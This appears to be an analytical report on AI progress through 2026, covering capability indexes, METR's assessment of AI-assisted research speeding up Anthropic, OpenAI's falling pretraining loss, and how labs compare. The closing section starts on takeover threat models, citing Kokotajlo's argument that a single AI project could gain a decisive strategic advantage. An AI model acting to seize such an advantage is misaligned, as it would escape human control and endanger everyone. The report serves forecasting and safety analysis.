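In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. It scored 159.2 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which was the highest score among the ten models listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). The AECI uses Epoch's method but adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about Epoch.

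Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examines whether Mythos Preview broke the trend. The model had no official score on Epoch's index, but outside analysts thought it was on trend there. On Anthropic's index, it appeared to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader pointed out that both judgements rested on the same data from Anthropic. The writer Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to include models from OpenAI and Google.

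The two judgements are compatible because one compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models and the other compares it with all developers' models. In March 2026 Anthropic's best public model was 3.6 points behind OpenAI's, so Anthropic could make a large jump and still end up close to the frontier's trend line, which was at about 159.5 in early April.

Mythos Preview has no ECI score, so estimates of how long rivals took to match it depend on the score assumed. If it was on trend, GPT-5.5 Pro passed it before the end of April. If it was already as good as Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June, the first rival to pass it was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, about five months after Mythos Preview. Either estimate could understate its lead in computer security, since the ECI is a general index that leaves out many of Epoch's hacking benchmarks.

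Mythos Preview appears to have been part of a longer acceleration, based on Anthropic's later models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of AECI scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the data quite well. METR judged that a jump with no change in slope did not fit. The exact ratio is uncertain because dprkay had to guess which unnamed models on the graph belonged to the Mythos family.

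### The standings at the end of 2026

GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI back in first place on the ECI in September, with a score of 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that it leads a separate index by the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points. Its reported ECI score of 173 is 5 points above Epoch's trend line for that date, or about four months of progress. That is still just inside the 90 percent range Epoch gives for the next record. The frontier may be starting to speed up again, but one model is not enough to establish that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra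 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names an updated version of Astra as the other model at the top of the ECI.

Google has come closer with Gemini 4. In October a version called Carbon, open only to selected users, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Google released another version, Neon, on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The order differs on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. They thought Neon was much improved but overrated.

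The wider field became more even between September 2025 and September 2026. The gap on the ECI between the highest and lowest of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot fell from 17 points to 7, or about six months of progress. Most of the change came from Meta, which had been far behind the others. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were more than 4 points ahead of the other six labs, which were within about 2 points of one another.

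The top two labs have not steadily converged. The leader's margin over the second lab grew from 1 point to 7.5 in late 2024, shrank to 2 by January 2026, and grew to almost 6 that spring before falling to almost zero. Fable 5.2 may have widened it again, and Lifland notes that by early December Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 7 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the AECI.

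## AI-assisted research inside Anthropic

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half, and the main reason is probably that AI now helps with the research. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reached this conclusion after eleven weeks of access to the company. Its estimate of the pace is fairly well supported, though the true figure could be much lower or higher. Outsiders have less evidence about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

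A faster pace of research gives a lab a gradual advantage, whereas AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 suddenly put DeepMind far ahead of its rivals. The faster lab gains a little every month, and it may do so for some time before its best model overtakes anyone else's.

### What METR could examine

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. AI R&D acceleration is the speedup in AI progress that comes from AI doing part of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used to train models.

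*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse particular requests. The evaluators worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. They could see when most employees got access to each model, which let them put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

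METR controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better training methods rather than more computing power), some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said this information could help other developers go faster. If that is true, Anthropic knows something useful that its rivals don't, so the redactions are weak evidence of a local advantage.

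The arrangement left METR somewhat dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

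### About twice the old pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes. The speed-up is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress increased in October 2025 to 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay reads METR's trend line after that date as rising about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rise about 15 points a year.

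The interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up.

Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. This judgement also drew on the redacted evidence, so the public cannot tell how much the other evidence should narrow the range. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and progress on open-ended work could have been faster or slower. Anthropic's best models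 are also nearing the top scores on many of the company's benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimated speed-up was about 1.7 times in Anthropic's documentation for one of its Haiku models and rose to about 1.9 times when the estimate included recent unreleased internal models. Public scores alone would have shown a smaller speed-up. The increase surprised people who follow the field closely. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

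### The estimate with every developer's models

When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the ratio of later growth to earlier growth fell to 1.4. This figure is better understood as another estimate of Anthropic's speed-up than as the growth rate of the whole field, because METR's interpretations of it concern how accurately the index scores Anthropic's models.

Other companies' models can affect Anthropic's scores because the index estimates the capabilities of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Suppose Anthropic's models do badly on a benchmark that most other models find easy. Without the other models' results, the benchmark looks hard, so a poor score on it barely lowers the estimates for Anthropic's models. Including those results makes the benchmark look easier, so the same score lowers the estimates more.

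METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. The first is that the AECI understated Anthropic's earlier capabilities, which made the later rise look too steep. A fairly small error would be enough. At 15 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 24 points between March 2024 and October 2025, and then 29 in the next year. If its models from around October 2025 should have scored 4 points higher, the earlier gain would be 28 points and the later one 25, and the ratio of the yearly rates would be 1.4.

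The other possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then overstate their models' general ability, and including them would distort the comparison, so 1.9 could be closer to the truth. Testing every company's models on new tasks that nobody could have trained for would help settle this. If the other models' scores fell much more than Anthropic's, this explanation would be more plausible.

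### Separating AI from compute and hiring

Anthropic was already adding computing power and staff before October 2025, and this growth contributed to the earlier pace of progress. Steady growth in either would keep progress at about the same rate, so they could explain a speed-up only if at least one grew faster than before. METR checked the record of training compute and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

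Hiring is harder to rule out. METR had staffing data, but a count of employees does not show how much the best new researchers contributed. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes brought up hiring. One thought it mattered most, and the other ranked it in the top two. A third researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

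METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. Much of the reasoning behind it is redacted, so the 80 percent estimate deserves less confidence than the change in slope.

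The interviews suggest how AI could have made a difference. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI was mainly helping people do research and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

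An earlier METR experiment also found that AI was of limited use without people. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. METR estimated that improving the record by 1 percent took about $2,500 of human labour. It then gave AI agents more than $10,000 each to improve it further. The best agents made real progress, but people were the better investment above a certain budget, which varied by model and was at most about $3,000. The experiment did not measure people and AI working together, which METR thinks is what sped up Anthropic.

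### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The extra code may be more verbose or less useful, and researchers also have to think of ideas and interpret results.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates what the extra code was worth. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and they now produce M times as much code but do everything else at the old speed, a standard economic formula makes their total output

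M^β

times as large. With half their time on coding and eight times the code, this is √8, or 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI-written code is also nearly twice as wordy, the figure falls to about 2.

Even that does not make research 2.5 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to

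L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is the researchers' output and C is computing power. If C stays the same, research becomes twice as fast only when researchers get 3.5 times as much done. The table applies both formulas to Kwa's figures for each quarter, with β at one half and 2021–2024 as the baseline.

| Quarter | Code per person | Researchers' output | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
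| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These figures are rough, but the timing supports METR's view that AI was not the whole cause. AI help with code would have sped up research by only about 30 percent in the quarter when the acceleration began, and the models Anthropic finished that quarter came partly from its earlier research. By spring 2026 the calculated speed-up was close to the one METR measured.

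Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be working much faster than this. Part of a model's improvement comes from training compute, whose growth has not sped up. For overall progress to double, training methods would therefore have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better methods, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks they may now need to work about ten times as fast.

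In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but it is weak confirmation because METR regards the polls as very loose evidence and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain would make research 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate of overall progress.

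### Later reasoning training or a larger model

If large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, AI assistance is not needed to explain the speed-up. OpenAI sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Epoch AI measured a 90 percent acceleration of the whole frontier that year, while OpenAI was driving it, and METR's ratio for Anthropic is 1.9, which is also a 90 percent increase.

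The late start fits this explanation well, and so does METR's view that other factors mattered in 2025. METR also notes that Anthropic progressed rather slowly before the change, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

METR's finding about training compute does not by itself rule this out. A company can shift computing power from the first stage of training to reinforcement learning without making its total grow any faster. METR could check for such a shift because it had figures for the computing power in each area, but readers of the public assessment cannot.

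A second rival explanation is that Anthropic's scores made a one-time jump because its Mythos models are larger. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, scored only about 1 point above that trend. If better research methods had caused the jump, one would expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited more.

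A step of that size could explain a good part of the speed-up. Anthropic gained about 29 points in the year after October 2025, 14 more than it would have at the old pace. Without the 5.8-point step, the gain is about 23 points, or 1.5 times the old pace. dprkay got a similar result by fitting a step and a change of slope together, and guesses that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old pace.

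Later models make it unlikely that Mythos caused only a single step. Mowshowitz thinks a single step could explain the public models' results, but not those of the unreleased models. When dprkay excluded the Mythos models, the rest improved by about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models did. Larger size cannot directly explain why smaller models began improving faster, but it could do so indirectly if Anthropic trained them on the outputs of Mythos models.

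The most useful data would show how much computing power Anthropic needed at each date to reach a fixed score, with separate figures for each stage of training. If AI makes researchers more productive, the computing power needed should have begun to fall faster in every stage where researchers use AI. If reasoning training is the main cause, most of the extra progress should come from reinforcement learning, and should rise and fall with the computing power Anthropic uses for it. If model size is the main cause, progress among models of the same size should have sped up little, except through what they learned from larger models.

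METR saw estimates of this kind, but Anthropic redacted them. Even without them, scores over the next year will help tell the explanations apart. A move to larger models or more reasoning training should give a temporary boost unless Anthropic keeps increasing both, while AI assistance should become more useful as the models improve. More than one explanation can be true, and the evidence fits a mixture in which AI assistance has grown more important since late 2025.

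### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automation rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

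Earlier in the year, Anthropic had treated this kind of acceleration as some way off. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it argued that there was very little danger of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and said the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In April, Anthropic said its acceleration was still "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI.

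By August Anthropic was less sure, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvements. Benzinga (2026) reported that in its next Risk Report the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate of just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

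In a securities filing on 2 November, Anthropic said it might soon meet its early warning threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. Three days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

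Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had said the day before, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress, and Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected.

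Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the same progress with different baselines. Suppose Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI it would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could then correctly say that AI had not doubled its speed, and METR could correctly say that Anthropic's speed had doubled.

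The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, which may be higher than the average rate METR used. If it were 20 percent higher, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to 1.6. On the public evidence, Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable but not certain. Anthropic's decision supports it, though outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind that decision.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The August report is a warning for anyone trying to detect a local advantage, because Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below 2 when its private figures were already so close to 2 that the difference meant little.

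### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also published figures on AI use in its research. According to dprkay, they show that the researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. The real cost to OpenAI may be much lower. Spending could not keep doubling every five weeks for long, since it would grow about a thousandfold in a year.

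These figures show that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure how much faster the research becomes. OpenAI's pace on the public index had already risen in 2024, before AI could have helped much, and shows no clear second change like Anthropic's. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is better evidence of a recent speed-up.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to a Decrypt article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

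The contrast with Anthropic suggests that Google did not share Anthropic's speed-up at that point. Google's steady pace on the public index matches its own account. But Google's internal index may differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter as much as the choice of baseline did for METR. Neither company has published enough to put their progress on one scale.

OpenAI and Google also have strong models, so if AI assistance were enough to double a lab's pace, they would probably speed up soon after Anthropic did. A lasting difference would suggest that Anthropic uses AI more effectively, has better internal models, or made more of its progress for other reasons. Better internal models could explain only a short delay. dprkay finds that two of Anthropic's unreleased models were 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public ones from the same dates, or only about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.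 By early December, Anthropic's best unreleased model was 7 points ahead of Fable 5.2, or about three months.

Google may already be seeing a similar speed-up. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This could mean that AI had begun to speed up Google's research since October, or that it was only making up for the growing difficulty of finding new improvements, leaving the pace steady. The lab's internal index for the following months would show which is true. If it has turned upwards, Anthropic's speed-up was probably an early case of something that other leading labs can also achieve, and Anthropic's advantage from it may have lasted about a year.

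## OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

Since early 2026, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. The main cause is probably that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for almost three years and then caught up, though AI assistance and better methods may also have contributed. The broad capability indexes show no similar acceleration, so outsiders could not measure the change until OpenAI published its figures in November 2026.

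### How to calculate the loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions. They give the model text it has not seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the results. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity.

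Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.2, so the model was about as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

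Loss usually falls in a predictable way as developers use more computing power. A common form of this scaling law is

L = E + A/C^α,

where L is the loss, C is computing power, and A and α are constants. E is a floor that no model can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable. Better training methods work much like extra computing power, so researchers often combine the two as "effective compute".

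Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 20 percent of the loss above the floor. If the loss starts 0.50 above the floor, it falls by 0.10, then 0.08, then 0.064. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the loss should therefore fall steadily and slow down a little over time. In 2026, the decline in OpenAI's loss sped up instead.

### OpenAI's figures and METR's fit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He accepted that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. OpenAI tested all the models on the same unseen code from its own codebase.

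The table gives some of the results, with scores on Anthropic's AECI where available. The first two losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the other figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
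| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |

METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss across the 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model, and including it would probably make the second line steeper.

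At least seven of the 13 models came out before the break, so the steep line is fitted to at most six points, spread over about nine months. That is enough to show that the loss fell faster, but not to measure the speed-up precisely. The ratio of the later slope to the early one ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The early slope is so small that slight changes in it alter the ratio a lot. With a later slope of 0.156, an early slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 would give 10.

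The early line also combines two different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, the first fall took a year, and the 2026 pace was only about twice as fast as that. The sevenfold figure therefore depends heavily on how little OpenAI's pretraining improved between 2023 and 2025.

Some of the flat period could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and if the new one splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model has about 11 percent higher loss per token. This could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain a break in 2026.

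The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve was an artefact, because OpenAI had tested its models only on code and recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on code, web text and other material and found that the choice of test material made little difference to his results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models might differ. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

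### More compute, better methods or AI assistance

A larger training run can lower the loss. GPT-4.5 was bigger than OpenAI's other models of the time and had a loss of 0.876, which no later OpenAI model matched until GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. But according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and its release added to doubts about whether larger pretraining runs were worth the money.

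The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the effective compute needed for the 2026 fall. OpenAI's loss went from about 0.90 with GPT-5.2, in December 2025, to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra less than a year later. If a tenfold increase in effective compute removes 20 percent of the loss above the floor, the fall required about 15 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.3, or 80 times as much with a floor of 0.5. Nobody knows the real floor, and Pachocki names this as one of four limitations of the measure, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

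OpenAI could have achieved such an increase by using more chips, by using them better, or both. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute would be enough to explain the fall in loss, but if they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

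Evidence from Anthropic shows that leading models do not always need enormous training runs. Several American laws use a threshold of 10^26 training calculations to identify the most advanced models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, and often far less, 机器之心 reports. Better methods could therefore explain much of OpenAI's progress too, but OpenAI may have used its chips quite differently.

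AI assistance could have helped OpenAI find those methods, as METR believes it did at Anthropic. It is a weaker explanation for the start of the acceleration, because OpenAI did much of the research behind its early 2026 models when AI agents were less useful. AI may have contributed more to GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model than to the first models after the break. Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, so he apparently thinks the largest effects are still to come.

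### Two years of delayed gains

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that most of the jump needs no new force to explain it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, though its researchers kept finding improvements. It then solved its problems and applied the accumulated improvements together. It also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could quickly train a series of larger models.

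The main public evidence is a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's break. gw estimates that five or six months separated it from the base model behind GPT-6.2, long enough for a large training run of three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for omitting it.

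The loss figures fit this account fairly well. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.15 in three years and eight months, an average of 0.041 a year. Steady research could have produced the whole fall if most of its results reached OpenAI's models late. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the improvement came after April 2026. If gw is right, the larger training runs that followed Spud probably mattered more than Spud itself.

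This would be a local jump caused by catching up. OpenAI's pretraining improved suddenly compared with its own past, but part of the improvement only made up for earlier delays. As with leapfrogging, only the improvement beyond that could give OpenAI a new lead. OpenAI's strength in reasoning training may have hidden how far its pretraining had fallen behind, since its finished models still led the public rankings for most of that time.

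Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. From 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI's loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at METR's recent rate, but in more than nine months at the long-run average of 0.041 a year. If the loss falls more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog and spare computing power, gw's explanation will look better. If it keeps falling at the recent rate through 2027, better methods or AI assistance will probably be the larger cause, unless OpenAI keeps increasing the size of its training runs just as fast.

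### Progress that does not lower the loss

A developer's models can also improve a lot while pretraining loss barely changes. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the AECI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored 12 points below o3.

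Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had the same loss, 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to about 133 and then to 140.5. A rival who saw only the losses would have missed the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models improve without a lower pretraining loss. He examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their ECI scores from their losses and release dates. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. If leading companies are similar, roughly half of their progress would not appear in a plot of pretraining loss.

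Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows OpenAI's scores rising faster in early 2026, even though its pretraining loss had begun falling much faster. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI could have gained mainly from better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and more from pretraining in 2026. Its capability scores might then have risen steadily even though the source of the gains had changed.

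METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and this one offers only a possible explanation. The explanation is plausible given how much o1 and o3 improved without a lower pretraining loss. A steady capability trend can therefore hide sudden changes even within a single company.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented them as a response to Pachocki and explained why loss alone is a poor basis for limiting AI development. The average yearly fall in the table is based on the losses in the 机器之心 article. That article dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September, but the table uses 9 November, when Anthropic released the model. With the September date, the fall for released models would be about 0.031 a year instead of 0.022.

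| Period | First and last models | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 1 (0.313) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.279) | 0.027 |
| June 2024 to April 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (0.250) | 0.016 |
| April to November 2026, released models | Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) | 0.022 |
| April to November 2026, with unreleased models | Claude Mythos Preview to the best unreleased model (0.225) | 0.043 |

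Anthropic's loss did not clearly start falling faster when OpenAI's did. The loss of its released models fell only from 0.250 to 0.248 between April and August 2026, while OpenAI's was falling quickly. Between April and the release of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's released models improved at about their average pace since 2023, or about one and a half times that pace if the September date is right. Judging by its unreleased models, Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up to about twice the average pace, but probably starting some months after OpenAI's.

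This comparison supports gw's explanation. According to Techkoll, METR thinks OpenAI's break may look sharper partly because its loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. Catching up is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's smaller acceleration, because Anthropic had no comparable stall. Better methods, more computing power or AI assistance may have sped up both companies, and OpenAI may have also gained from catching up.

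Anthropic's loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761 were measured on different sets of code, so the two figures can't be compared, and the lower one doesn't mean that Claude predicts text better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even comparing slopes requires caution, because the same improvement in a model could lower the loss by different amounts on the two sets. Comparing each company's recent pace with its own earlier pace, as the ratios here do, is safer.

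Finding out whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead in pretraining would require testing both companies' base models on the same new text and measuring loss per character, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. Ivanov's work on open-weight models shows that such tests are practical when outsiders can run the models. For their best unreleased models, the two companies would have to run the tests themselves or let independent evaluators do so.

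## When a temporary lead becomes decisive

Since 2024, rivals have usually matched the best public language model within one to seven months. A lead that short could still become decisive if AI sped up AI research so much that a lag of a few months meant an enormous gap in capability. Nobody knows whether research can speed up that much. The leading labs also use private models that are a few months ahead of their public ones, and keeping a model private blocks some of the ways rivals catch up.

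### Kokotajlo's model

In a 2019 essay published by AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or the ability to take over the world, even if progress stayed gradual. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would gain this advantage.

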